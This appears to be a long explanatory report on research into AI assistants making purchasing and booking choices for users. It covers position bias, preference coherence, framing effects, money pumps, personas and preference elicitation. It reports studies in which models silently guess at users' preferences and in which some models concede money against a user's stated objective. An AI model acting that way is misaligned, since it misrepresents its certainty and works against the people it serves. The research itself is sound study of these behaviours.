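In one published example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. In its reasoning, it wrote that $30 was more, but it went back and forth and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money. A single example doesn't show how often such errors occur. This error would also be less likely when an assistant chooses for a user, because it is clear who receives the money.

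Buchanan and Foster found that position bias grew when they had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing an investment. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. Measured this way, the bias grew for the other three models too, though for Qwen 3 8B it also switched from the first position to the second. A model could therefore become more consistent in its arithmetic while the order of the options influenced its choices more.

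A model could satisfy every axiom and still make choices that don't suit the user. In a separate test with no stated goal, Qwen3-4B with reasoning chose almost exactly by average payoff. It would turn down a guaranteed €90 for a one-in-ten chance of €1,000, because the gamble is worth €100 on average. That choice is coherent, but most people who need the money for next week's rent would want the €90.

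### Consistent within one wording

A model can score well on the axioms and still show strong framing effects, because testers usually compare answers to questions worded the same way. If a different wording shifts all the answers together, the answers within each set can still be consistent with one another.

The investment study gives a clear example. Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's choices with the utility function

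V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. They estimated β separately for three wordings of the prompt. Take one investment with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 50%. For Qwen 3 14B, the estimates imply the following, leaving position bias aside:

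| Wording | Transitivity | β | Chance of choosing the riskier investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.983 | 0.0033 | 31% |
| Compact table | 0.966 | 0.0039 | 20% |
| Neutral sentences | 1.000 | 0.0021 | 69% |

The model's investment rankings contain almost no cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) under any one wording of the prompt, and it always prefers higher return with lower risk. However, a user who rephrased her request would probably get a different investment. A tester who used only one of these prompts would find coherent preferences and have no sign that the other prompts produce different ones.

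Tak and colleagues produced an even larger shift by telling Qwen3-4B to pretend to feel fear. The model then almost never gambled, however good the odds, while its compliance with the axioms dropped only slightly. Always taking the certain amount is a coherent policy, so an assistant that switched to it because a user sounded worried might remain coherent and still serve her badly.

### Do preferences become more coherent as models improve?

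Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim about coherence. In *Utility Engineering*, they argue that language models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. They studied much broader choices than budgets or investments. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer.

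The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, typically ten times per order, and combined the answers into one probability for each pair. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted the answers. Under this model, the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

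where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fit is a test of coherence because the utilities also have to predict choices between pairs that the researchers did not use to estimate them.

The predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These models also had circular preferences less often. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes would form a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time.

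This is good evidence that the larger models apply some stable ranking. It is weaker evidence about close decisions, because many of the 500 outcomes are easy to rank against each other, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact. Choosing between €5 and an hour of the user's time is much harder, and a model could rank the 500 outcomes well without having a firm price for the hour.

A coherent ranking can also be objectionable. According to the same study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although its answer may contradict this if someone asks about the preference directly.

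### What forced choices and averaging can hide

Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" can make a ranking look more meaningful than it is. A model that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would have no circles, and a single utility function would predict its choices perfectly. The low rate of circles therefore shows that a model follows some ordering, but the tester has to examine the ordering to find out whether it reflects anything like values. The models' rankings are clearly not alphabetical, but a forced choice also prevents them from answering that they have no preference. *Mind the Gap* found that many models stay neutral almost every time they are allowed to.

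Averaging over the two orders raises a different problem, because it can show a preference between two options even when the model usually chooses whichever comes first. Suppose x has a score 1 point higher than y, and the option that comes first gets a bonus of 2 points. Then x leads by 3 points when it comes first, and y leads by 1 when it comes first, so the model will usually choose the first option in both cases. But the correction takes half the difference between the two leads, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which gives a preference for x. Buchanan and Foster use this correction in their transitivity test, and the averaging in Mazeika and colleagues' study has a similar effect.

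Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options is a sensible way to find out what it would prefer without position bias. However, a user gets the corrected choice only if her assistant also asks the question in both orders and combines the answers. A high transitivity score based on averaged answers could therefore overstate how consistent her assistant's choices are.

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two orders of the options by arguing that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference. In their main example, GPT-4o chose "A" whether the first option was $3,000 or a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered the sum to $1,000, it chose the car in both. Treating the "always A" answers as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

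These results show that position bias doesn't erase a model's preferences, but they don't establish that the bias expresses indifference. A fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide only the close cases. A tester could compare the two explanations by trying more sums between $1,000 and $10,000. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $5,000, it could not be exactly indifferent between the car and both sums. If it were, it would also be indifferent between $3,000 and $5,000, and it presumably prefers the larger sum.

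Tak and colleagues count an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues count it as indifference, which is compatible with a coherent ranking. A model that often picked the label "A" in both orders could therefore look incoherent in one study and coherent in the other.

This may also explain part of why more capable models do better. Position bias is more common in smaller models, and averaging turns choices based on position into coin tosses, which often form circles when the researchers sample from them. As models improve, they base more of their choices on the outcomes. That is progress for a user, though it could mean only that the models have become better at reading both options.

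To check whether the rankings depended on the prompt, Mazeika and colleagues changed its language, spelling, phrasing and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the utilities remained strongly correlated. But exchange rates could still have changed, as they did when Trhlik and colleagues changed the task, and how an assistant spends a user's money depends on those rates.

### Do people's preferences go round in circles?

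A common defence of language models is that people are inconsistent too. The classic evidence on circular preferences is *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered students gambles in which a slightly higher prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. One gamble paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, the next $4.75 with a chance of 8 in 24, and so on down to $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Spinners showed the chances without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

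Many of the students chose the higher prize when they compared neighbouring options in the series, but the better chance of winning when they compared the two ends. Their choices therefore formed a cycle. However, Tversky had selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because they had shown signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so the results don't indicate how common it is.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) challenged the interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They argue that a person's most frequent choices can form a circle even if she never has circular preferences at any one moment. Suppose a user's ranking of appointment times depends on her mood, and each of these rankings applies a third of the time:

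- morning, noon, evening
- noon, evening, morning
- evening, morning, noon

Choices can look circular when a user's preferences change from day to day. Suppose she is equally likely to hold any of three rankings, each listed from best to worst: morning, noon, evening; noon, evening, morning; or evening, morning, noon. Each ranking is transitive, but if a tester asks on many different days, she will choose morning over noon, noon over evening, and evening over morning, each about two-thirds of the time. "Transitivity of Preferences" (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reanalysed Tversky's data and results from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that much of the evidence for circular preferences was compatible with changing but transitive ones.

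People may therefore be more coherent than the classic experiments suggest, which weakens the defence of the models. Some of the models' circles, such as those of Claude 4.5 Haiku, can be excused by the same argument, because Buchanan and Foster also compare the more frequent answers to separate questions. These circles still aren't harmless, since a seller can profit from either kind.

### How a circle costs money

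The clinic in the money-pump example earned €3 by selling the assistant the evening slot, then the noon slot, then the original morning slot again. The clinic can repeat this cycle. After ten rounds, the user has lost €30 and still has her morning appointment, even though the assistant ranked each slot it bought above the one it gave up.

The clinic can also make money from an assistant whose choices vary. Suppose the assistant's ranking changes at random from one offer to the next, like the user's moods, and each improvement is worth more than €1 to it. It will accept two-thirds of the clinic's offers. If the clinic repeats any offer the assistant refuses, 30 offers will bring in about €20, even though the assistant's ranking is transitive at each decision.

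Changing the wording can also make choices circular. Suppose Qwen 3 14B manages €10,000 for a user and bases each choice on the values estimated from its answers. A fund company describes the two investments from the earlier table in neutral sentences, and the assistant pays a €50 fee to move into the riskier one. The company then describes the same investments in a compact table, and the assistant pays another €50 to move back. The user ends up with the original investment and €100 less. A transitivity test that uses only one of the wordings would not detect this.

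A real seller would have to find a circle, keep each fee below what the assistant will pay for the change, and trade with an assistant that treats every offer as new. Finding a circle may be easier with a language model than with a person, because a company can ask a model thousands of questions for a few dollars. A pattern it finds may also work on every user whose assistant runs on that model.

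As a simple safeguard, the assistant could keep a record of its trades and refuse to pay for anything it has already given up, unless the user's situation has changed. This would stop the clinic after two sales, but by then the user would have spent €2 to move from the morning slot to noon, which the assistant itself ranks lower.

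## Telling the model what the user prefers

Most of the tests so far gave the assistant no information about the user's tastes and measured its default choices. A real user can describe herself in a line or two, show the assistant her past choices, write down what she wants, or answer its questions. All four methods leave gaps in what the assistant knows about her preferences, and its choices depend heavily on how it fills them.

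### A student and a business traveller

Reusens and colleagues added personas to their test of choices between hotel rooms. One persona was a business traveller whose company "is fully paying for everything" and wants her to be as comfortable as possible. The other was a student on holiday who wants to travel the world "as budget-friendly as possible". The table shows what access to the hotel's club was then worth, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

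| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all) |
| Student | −190 | 160 | always cheapest | 411 (leisure) |
| Student and three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | always cheapest | 411 (leisure) |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |

For the student, Gemini always booked the cheapest room. Prices in the test rise in steps of HK$400 (about US$52), so it never paid even HK$400 more for any combination of better features. The other two models took the cheapest room more than 95% of the time. Their few remaining choices produce odd values, which imply, for example, that Llama would pay HK$190 to avoid the club.

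Booking the lowest listed price can cost the student more on average, although the persona asks for the lowest possible budget and a human travel agent might take that just as literally. Suppose a room costs HK$1,600 without a refund for cancelling and HK$2,000 with one. If q is the chance that she cancels, the refundable room costs her HK$2,000 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than HK$1,600 when q is above 20%. A student who is more likely than that to cancel should therefore book the refundable room.

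Gemini's value for the business traveller, about US$12,000 a night for breakfast and cocktails, looks absurdly high, especially since the business and leisure guests in the hotel's survey differed by only HK$102. Some of the rise is reasonable, because the persona makes the price irrelevant to the user, while real business guests may have a travel budget or a boss who checks their expenses. No two rooms in the test differ in price by more than HK$1,600, so any value far above that shows only that price hardly affected the model's choices.

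A more serious problem is that the persona didn't correct the models' priorities. Business guests valued the harbour view (HK$906) more than the club. Gemini valued the club at about three times the view without a persona, and at more than five times with the business persona. For GPT-4o, the ratio rose from about 12 to 42. The persona described how much to spend but not what to spend it on, so the models used their defaults. A business traveller who wanted the harbour view would be even less likely to get it than if she had given no information.

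### Three past bookings

An assistant with access to a user's old bookings can learn from the choices she made. Reusens and colleagues simulated this by adding one or three earlier choices to the prompt. In some versions the user had always taken the cheaper room, and in others the more expensive one.

After three expensive choices, the value of club access was 6.4 times the default for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. Llama's value for the harbour view rose almost 26-fold. Three cheap choices lowered most values, but they raised the value of the view for all three models, perhaps because the cheaper rooms in those examples had one. The researchers also wrote a single cheap choice by hand to make the contrast clear. It lowered all of Llama's and Gemini's values but raised all of GPT-4o's except the one for the minibar.

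Three choices aren't enough evidence for increases this large. If the user once paid HK$400 extra for a room with both a view and club access, we can't tell how much of that was for the club, or whether she would have paid HK$500. Even a choice with the largest price gap in the test would show only that she valued one room at least HK$1,600 more than the other. An assistant that started with a sensible estimate of what hotel guests would pay should raise it somewhat after three such bookings, but not tenfold.

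The examples themselves may partly explain this result. Reusens and colleagues generated the three pairs at random and always marked the more expensive room as the user's choice, so the user may have paid extra for a room that was worse in several respects. Someone who does that repeatedly seems to like high prices for their own sake. When the researchers combined these examples with the business persona, Gemini began to favour higher prices when everything else was equal, so a hotel could have won its bookings by charging more.

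Combining the student persona with three cheap choices worked better for Llama. Its values were all positive again, and some were fairly close to those of leisure guests, such as HK$582 for the view (guests: HK$726) and HK$164 for a refund (guests: HK$115).

A fairer test of learning from past choices would use a simulated user for whom the tester knows how much each feature is worth, such as HK$771 for the view and HK$437 for the club. The tester would work out which room she would choose from each past pair, show the assistant 3, 10 or 30 of those choices, and count how often it then picks the room she would pick.

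### Showing or telling

With real people, a tester can hold back some of their choices and see whether an assistant predicts them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used this method to compare past choices with written instructions. The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, some of which offered a safer, smaller prize against a riskier, larger one. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote a prompt explaining to an AI agent how to choose for them. They then chose between 13 new pairs. The researchers paid out one randomly selected decision, which could be the participant's own or an agent's, so participants had a reason to write a useful prompt.

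Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

| What Claude had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

Giving the model past choices worked slightly better than giving it written prompts, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4 gave similar results. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75% right, so Claude was using the choices about as well as conventional methods can.

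Two past choices were enough to match the written prompt if they came from pairs of lotteries that were hard to compare, or from pairs designed to expose common departures from economic theory. Easy pairs helped less because most people choose the same lottery, so the choice reveals little about how one person's preferences differ from another's.

The written prompts did worse mainly because most people left information out. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves, so text can convey the information. The results slightly overstate how well the human prompts did, since Ellis and Huang excluded six participants whose prompts were completely uninformative.

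Some preferences are also hard to put into words. Many people would take a guaranteed €30 over an 80% chance of €40, but would take a 20% chance of €40 over a 25% chance of €30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both pairs. If someone with this pattern tells the model to "play it safe", the instruction fits only her first choice. Prompts and past choices worked about equally well for participants who showed no such patterns, but the advantage of past choices grew by about 1.5 percentage points with each pattern a participant showed.

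The design favours past choices in one respect, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A user's old hotel bookings are a poorer guide when she travels with a baby for the first time, but she could tell the model about the baby in one written sentence.

### Who benefits from written instructions

People differ in how well they instruct an agent. Past choices gave better predictions than the written prompt for 46% of participants, while the prompt did better for 28%. Imas and colleagues (2025), cited by Ellis and Huang, found that people vary considerably in their ability to state their preferences, and that these differences lead to different economic outcomes when AI agents make the decisions. An assistant that relies on written instructions may therefore serve articulate users better, even if it follows everyone's instructions equally well.

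Letting users decide which information to provide doesn't solve the problem. Ellis and Huang also had participants decide whether an agent would work from their choices or their prompt. Among those for whom the source made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance.

Giving the assistant both sources seems the obvious answer, but then it has to decide which one to follow when they conflict. The two sources led Claude to different predictions in 25% of cases. When Claude had both, it followed the prompt in 67% of those conflicts, while GPT-5.4 followed it in 49% of its own. The paper gives no overall score for an agent with both, but the published figures allow an estimate. If d is the share of Claude's conflicts in which the past choices were right, then

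0.25 × d − 0.25 × (1 − d) = 0.74 − 0.71

and d is 0.56. Claude therefore leaned towards the source that was right slightly less often. Suppose it kept to the shared prediction whenever the sources agreed, and its leaning in the other cases had nothing to do with which source was right. It would then score about 72%, less than with past choices alone. If it could always tell which source to trust, it would score 85%.

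A user may also have good reason to want the assistant to follow what she says rather than what she has chosen before. If she has always booked rooms with wine in the minibar and now writes that she wants to drink less, an assistant that perfectly predicts her next booking may be letting her down. Ellis and Huang note that present bias could make a user's choices conflict with what she says she wants, and that it is then unclear which expresses her true preference.

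### When a clear statement leaves the answer open

A user's instructions can be clear and still not settle the decision. Suppose she ranks a harbour view first, club access second and a refundable booking third. One room has only the view, while another at the same price has only the other two. Her ranking doesn't show whether she values the view more than the other two combined or only slightly more than club access.

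Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B rankings of single items and asked them to compare pairs of bundles. When one bundle was better item by item, the models nearly always identified it. When the ranking didn't determine which bundle was better, they still chose one in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking.

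The models almost always picked the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held more than 20. In the hotel example, an assistant following this rule would book the room with the view. That could be right, but the user would usually have no warning that the assistant had guessed, because the models mentioned that they were making an assumption in at most 17% of their answers.

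Putting the questions in everyday language didn't help. In one version, the ranking described a person's favourite foods, and the model had to decide whether she would prefer, for example, sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya. The ranking didn't include the trade-offs needed to decide, but GPT-5.2 never answered that it couldn't tell, and GPT-OSS did so once in 60 questions. Both models apparently detect missing items more easily than missing trade-offs, since they identified the problem between 33% and 53% of the time when a question included an item that wasn't in the ranking.

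Users often reveal their preferences one comparison at a time. If a user prefers the morning flight to the noon one and the noon flight to the evening one, a model can infer by transitivity that they prefer morning to evening. If no chain of comparisons connects two options, the model can't tell which one the user prefers. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models handle both cases, using up to 150 comparisons among 100 items. With the most comparisons, Claude followed every long chain correctly but never recognized when a preference couldn't be determined. GPT-5.2 recognized 97% of the cases that couldn't be determined but found the answer at the end of a long chain only 17% of the time, because it gave up too early.

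The researchers then offered "not enough information to decide" as one of the possible answers. All four models now recognized every open question of this kind, but Claude's score on the questions with long chains fell from 100% to 33%. An assistant that behaved like this would keep asking the user things she had already made clear.

Other remedies were no more reliable. Telling the models not to make assumptions didn't consistently fix the problem, and neither did giving them worked examples. When the models could write and run code, they built their assumption about bundles into the program. All four models have successors that may do better, but a company can't assume that they will.

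### When the assistant should ask

An open question doesn't always justify an interruption. If the user would be almost equally happy with either room, a wrong guess costs her little. Decision theorists measure the benefit of a question by comparing the best choice after hearing the answer with the best choice before:

value of asking = E[max u(a, θ)] − max E[u(a, θ)]

Here a is the assistant's choice, θ is the preference it doesn't know, u is how well the choice suits the user, and E is the average over the preferences she might have. The assistant should ask the user what she prefers when this value is greater than the inconvenience to her of being asked.

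Suppose club access adds HK$500 to the price, and she is equally likely to value it at HK$300 or HK$900. If the assistant books it without asking, she either loses HK$200 or gains HK$400, for an average gain of HK$100. If it asks first, it books the club only when she would gain HK$400, so her average gain is HK$200 and the question is worth HK$100 to her. But if the two possible values were HK$600 and HK$900, the question would be worth nothing, even though it would reveal just as much about her, because the assistant should book the club either way.

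Asking the user a question matters most when the answer could change the decision and a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The cheapest ticket may be nonrefundable and have an extremely long layover, which she forgot to rule out. Answering a question before the purchase would take her a few seconds.

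The formula works only if the assistant treats its estimate of the user's preferences as uncertain. A model that assumes the view outweighs everything else gives the alternative no weight, so it never calculates that it should ask. A company could get around this by adding a check outside the model. Ordinary software could repeat the decision with several plausible values for the club, such as HK$300, HK$600 and HK$900, and contact the user only if the booking changes.

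### How many questions it takes

Users will not put up with many questions, and the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of items. Six items make 64 bundles, counting the empty one. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as proxies that learn a little from a person and answer the remaining questions for her.

Some business schools assign course places with a system called Course Match. Students fill in a form, giving each course a value and marking pairs that go especially well or badly together, and they often make mistakes. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) simulated students who also wrote one description of what they wanted. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered about 300 comparisons between timetables for each student. The value of the resulting timetable was 19.3% higher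 than with the form alone. An earlier system, in which students answered 20 comparisons themselves, raised the value by 14.2% in the same simulation.

The proxy agreed with the student's preferences in only about 72% of the comparisons. This was enough because the researchers trained their system to tolerate errors, and random errors partly cancel out over 300 answers. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a simulated one that made purely random errors, the gain was 26.5% at 70% accuracy but 4% at 60%. At 55%, the students got worse timetables than with the form alone.

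The simulated proxy with 70% accuracy did better than the real one, which had 72%. The gap is barely larger than chance could easily explain, but it suggests that the real model's errors followed a pattern, so more comparisons would not cancel them out.

Real students would probably gain less than 19.3%. A language model wrote the descriptions with full access to each simulated student's values, including which courses complement each other. Few people would be that thorough, judging by the short prompts in Ellis and Huang's experiment. The gain also depended on the mistakes the simulated students made when filling in the form. When the researchers halved the settings that control those mistakes, the gain shrank to about 4% and could have been due to chance. Even with the usual mistakes, a quarter of the simulated students ended up with a worse timetable.

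Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, counted the questions a proxy asks to learn what a bidder prefers. In their simulated auctions, three bidders competed for six items, such as headphones and tablets, and each had a proxy that asked questions and placed bids. A conventional proxy asks what a bundle is worth, then removes one item at a time to find out which ones matter. With these proxies, the auction reached 75% of the highest possible total value after about ten exchanges with each bidder. Proxies that used GPT-4o mini to estimate the values of the other bundles needed four exchanges, or two if they also began with an open question.

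One answer to an open-ended question can replace many answers to narrow ones. In an example from the paper, a man at a farmers' market likes only red fruit and has a budget of $7. If he mentions this, his proxy can infer that a banana adds no value to any bundle and that he can't pay more than $7 for anything.

Open questions are less useful for finding exact values. In longer runs, Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid that started with the language model and later switched to conventional questions. The hybrid approximated a bidder's values much sooner than the conventional proxy, but needed about ten more exchanges to learn them exactly. Most assistants need only the approximation, because they have to pick the right room, not work out the exact sum at which the user would change her mind.

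These results also come from favorable conditions. GPT-4o mini played both the bidders and their proxies, and the descriptions that defined the bidders included dollar values for some bundles, which a real person may not have ready. The researchers cut the model's estimates by a quarter before bidding, so that a wrong guess was less likely to make the bidder overpay. This precaution would also suit a real assistant.

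A few well-chosen offers may be enough to estimate a single price, such as how much the user would have to be paid to spend an hour in the waiting room. Suppose the assistant knows only that her price is between €2 and €32. It could ask whether she would wait for €8 and, if she would, ask about €4. If she refuses €4, her price is between €4 and €8. Offers of €1 and €50 would be as much trouble for her to answer, but the assistant would learn nothing from them because both are outside the range it started with.

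## Whether test answers predict what an assistant does

Testers usually ask a model for one word about an imagined offer. An assistant that really manages someone's appointments and shopping reads web pages, compares several options, keeps notes from earlier conversations and sometimes pays. The company behind it also gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and can replace the underlying model at any time. Any of these differences could change a choice, but researchers have studied some much more than others:

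| What changes in use | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Several steps | An imagined job search and games of up to five rounds |
| Web pages and tools | Single purchases in a simulated shop and simplified business tasks |
| Memory | A few past choices in the prompt, but not months of notes |
| Standing instructions | Personas and short orders such as "ignore position" |
| Model updates | Purchases before and after one update |
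| Real payments | A $5 gift card, with about one trial per agent |

### Dividing a sum of money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compares a simple decision with one that requires looking ahead. The simple decision is the dictator game, in which one player chooses how to split a sum of money with another player, who has no say. The researchers tested ten models with public weights, most small enough to run on a single graphics card.

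Most of the models gave away a large share, often close to half, when they played the game themselves. To measure their dislike of inequality, the researchers fitted a utility function. For a player who gives away a share x of up to one half, it is

v = (1 − x) − a(1 − 2x)

where 1 − x is what she keeps, 1 − 2x is how far ahead she ends up, and a is how much she dislikes being ahead. Giving away another $1 costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so she should split the money equally if a is above 0.5 and keep everything if it is below. The estimates, converted from logarithms, are about 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4, 3.7 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cook and colleagues put the figure for people at about 0.42, from a review of earlier experiments.

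In a version of the game that is closer to an assistant's job, the model advises a player whose objective, as stated in the prompt, is to get as many points as possible. The best advice is therefore to give none away. Gemma 3, both Llama 4 models and both versions of Mistral Small came close to that, but Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised her to give away slightly more than half. An assistant that behaved like Phi 4 or OLMo 2 in a refund dispute would concede money that the user had asked it to get.

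Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% as an adviser and about 44% when it was told to be the player. A test that puts the model in the user's place could therefore predict poorly how it behaves as the user's assistant. However, only the adviser's prompt mentioned the objective, so the objective may matter more than the role.

The offers also changed when the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in this version. The change is partly reasonable, since few people think a trader owes such a buyer an equal share.

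### Looking for a job

In the second task, an unemployed worker collects a daily benefit and receives one job offer a day. If she accepts an offer, she earns its wage every day from then on. The prompt gives the benefit, today's offer, the average and spread of wages, and the chance that she dies on any given day. The model answers yes or no. The researchers asked about many wages to find the lowest one the model would accept, which implies how patient the model is.

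Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and every offer is either $120 or $200, with equal chances. If d is the value today of a dollar tomorrow, and r is the wage at which the worker is indifferent between accepting and waiting, then

d = (r − b) / (E[max(w, r)] − b)

where b is the benefit, w is tomorrow's offer and E is the average. For a worker who is indifferent at $120, the average in the formula is $160 and d is 20/60, or one third. Anyone who values tomorrow's dollar at more than 33 cents should turn down $120 and wait for $200.

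Some answers don't fit any level of patience. A worker who accepts $90 gives up $100 a day for less money, so the formula would give her a negative d. A worker who accepts $120 but refuses $200 has no lowest acceptable wage.

Nearly every model sometimes accepted less than the benefit. Gemma 3 almost always had a clear lowest wage it would accept, while the smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost anything. Even a clear lowest wage didn't always imply a possible level of patience. The sample sizes in the paper's regressions suggest that the researchers could calculate a level of patience from 81% of Gemma 3's lowest wages, 68% of Phi 4's and 43% of Phi 4 Reasoning's, a version trained to reason before answering.

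When they could calculate d, it mostly averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the story. For the same model and story, d typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as the benefit, wages and risk of death changed. A tester who measured patience with one set of wages could therefore badly mispredict the model's choices with another.

It is also doubtful that these figures measure a preference. The prompt tells the model to maximize lifetime income, so d should be the chance of surviving until the next day. If that chance is 99%, accepting $120 in the example is a mistake, whatever the model's preferences.

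Steering worked less well in the job search than in the dictator game. Personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator game offers, but only about 1% in its job search. The researchers also tried control vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity calculated from pairs of prompts that differ in a few words. These moved offers in the dictator game towards equal or selfish splits. In the job search, they changed Phi 4's patience but not Gemma 3's.

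Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex, but part of the difference comes from how they tested coherence. They acknowledge that the utility function for the dictator game can fit almost any behaviour, whereas the job search has strict conditions that a model can fail. The job search also involves less planning than it seems to, because each question covers a single offer and never takes the model through a week of refusals.

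### Preference, precision and lapses

An assistant can make a bad purchase because it values the wrong things, because it can't reliably tell two similar options apart, or because it occasionally chooses without regard to value. Abels and colleagues built a model that estimates these causes separately. For a choice between two options, the central part of it reduces to

P(better option) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−λg)) + ε/2

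Here g is how much the model prefers one option to the other. Precision, λ, is how closely its choices follow that difference. The lapse rate, ε, is the share of choices it makes as if by tossing a coin.

Suppose one assistant has a precision of 2 and never lapses, while a second has a precision of 20 but lapses 20% of the time. When the options differ by 1, the first picks the better one 88% of the time and the second 90%, so a tester could hardly tell them apart. When the options differ by only 0.1, the first is right 55% of the time and the second 80%. When they differ by 5, the first is practically always right, but the second picks the worse option one time in ten.

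The imprecise assistant's mistakes mostly do little harm, because they happen when the options are nearly equal. Lapses can be serious, and a tester can detect them only by including some very easy choices. A price of inconvenience is estimated from choices where the model is nearly indifferent, so it gives no information about lapses.

The full model also allows for a tendency to repeat the previous action, to plan only one step ahead or to give later rounds less weight. Abels and colleagues estimate these tendencies together with the preferences. Different combinations can sometimes explain the same choices, and they caution that their method does not uniquely separate the preferences from the other tendencies. For example, a language model that contributes little to a shared fund might give little weight to outcomes for others, or it might not plan for later rounds.

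### When tests and games disagree

Abels and colleagues used this method to compare what models choose in standard tests of preference with what they do in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen such tests and three two-player games about contributing to a fund, preventing a shared loss and using a limited resource. The model's partner was a simple program whose rule was given in the prompt.

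Suppose that in the fund game, a token that a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner, so she loses 0.4 by contributing it. A model that weighs both players' earnings equally should contribute, and one that considers only its own should not.

When the models were given no persona, their test answers implied that all three gave the two players' earnings roughly equal weight. In the games, they put almost all of that weight on their own earnings, and they gave less weight to the environmental effects of their choices than the tests implied. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

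The wording might explain part of the difference. Abels and colleagues tested only one description of each game, and a game with rounds and a partner may prompt more competitive behaviour than a question about dividing money.

Assigning personas made the results of the tests and games more similar. The correlation between the preferences the researchers intended and those they inferred from choices was 0.83 in the tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But there were large exceptions. When the persona cared only about the environment, the intended weight was 1, and the average inferred weight was 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, and 0.42 in the game about a limited resource. A company that relied on the tests would have expected its agent to follow the instruction in the limited-resource game too.

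Behaviour in one game was a better predictor of behaviour in another. Abels and colleagues took the preferences and error rates fitted to one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in the others. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model perfectly pursued its persona's preferences. This suggests testing an assistant on tasks that resemble its job. However, the three games are very similar, since every move is a number from 0 to 10, and two shopping tasks may have much less in common.

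### Buying from a simulated shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports experiments closer to everyday use. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each saw a screenshot of a shop with eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart. The prompt asked for a good choice for a typical person, so the purchases reflect the models' defaults. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly varied the positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to separate the effect of each.

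They fitted a logit model, as in the hotel study, but used the logarithm of the price. An advantage with weight β therefore offsets a percentage increase in price:

increase = e^(−β / β_price) − 1

For Claude, the weight on being in the top row is 1.224 and the weight on the price is −1.623, which gives an increase of 113%. If everything else is equal, Claude is as likely to buy a $42.50 stapler from the top row as a $20 one from the bottom row. The published weights imply these increases:

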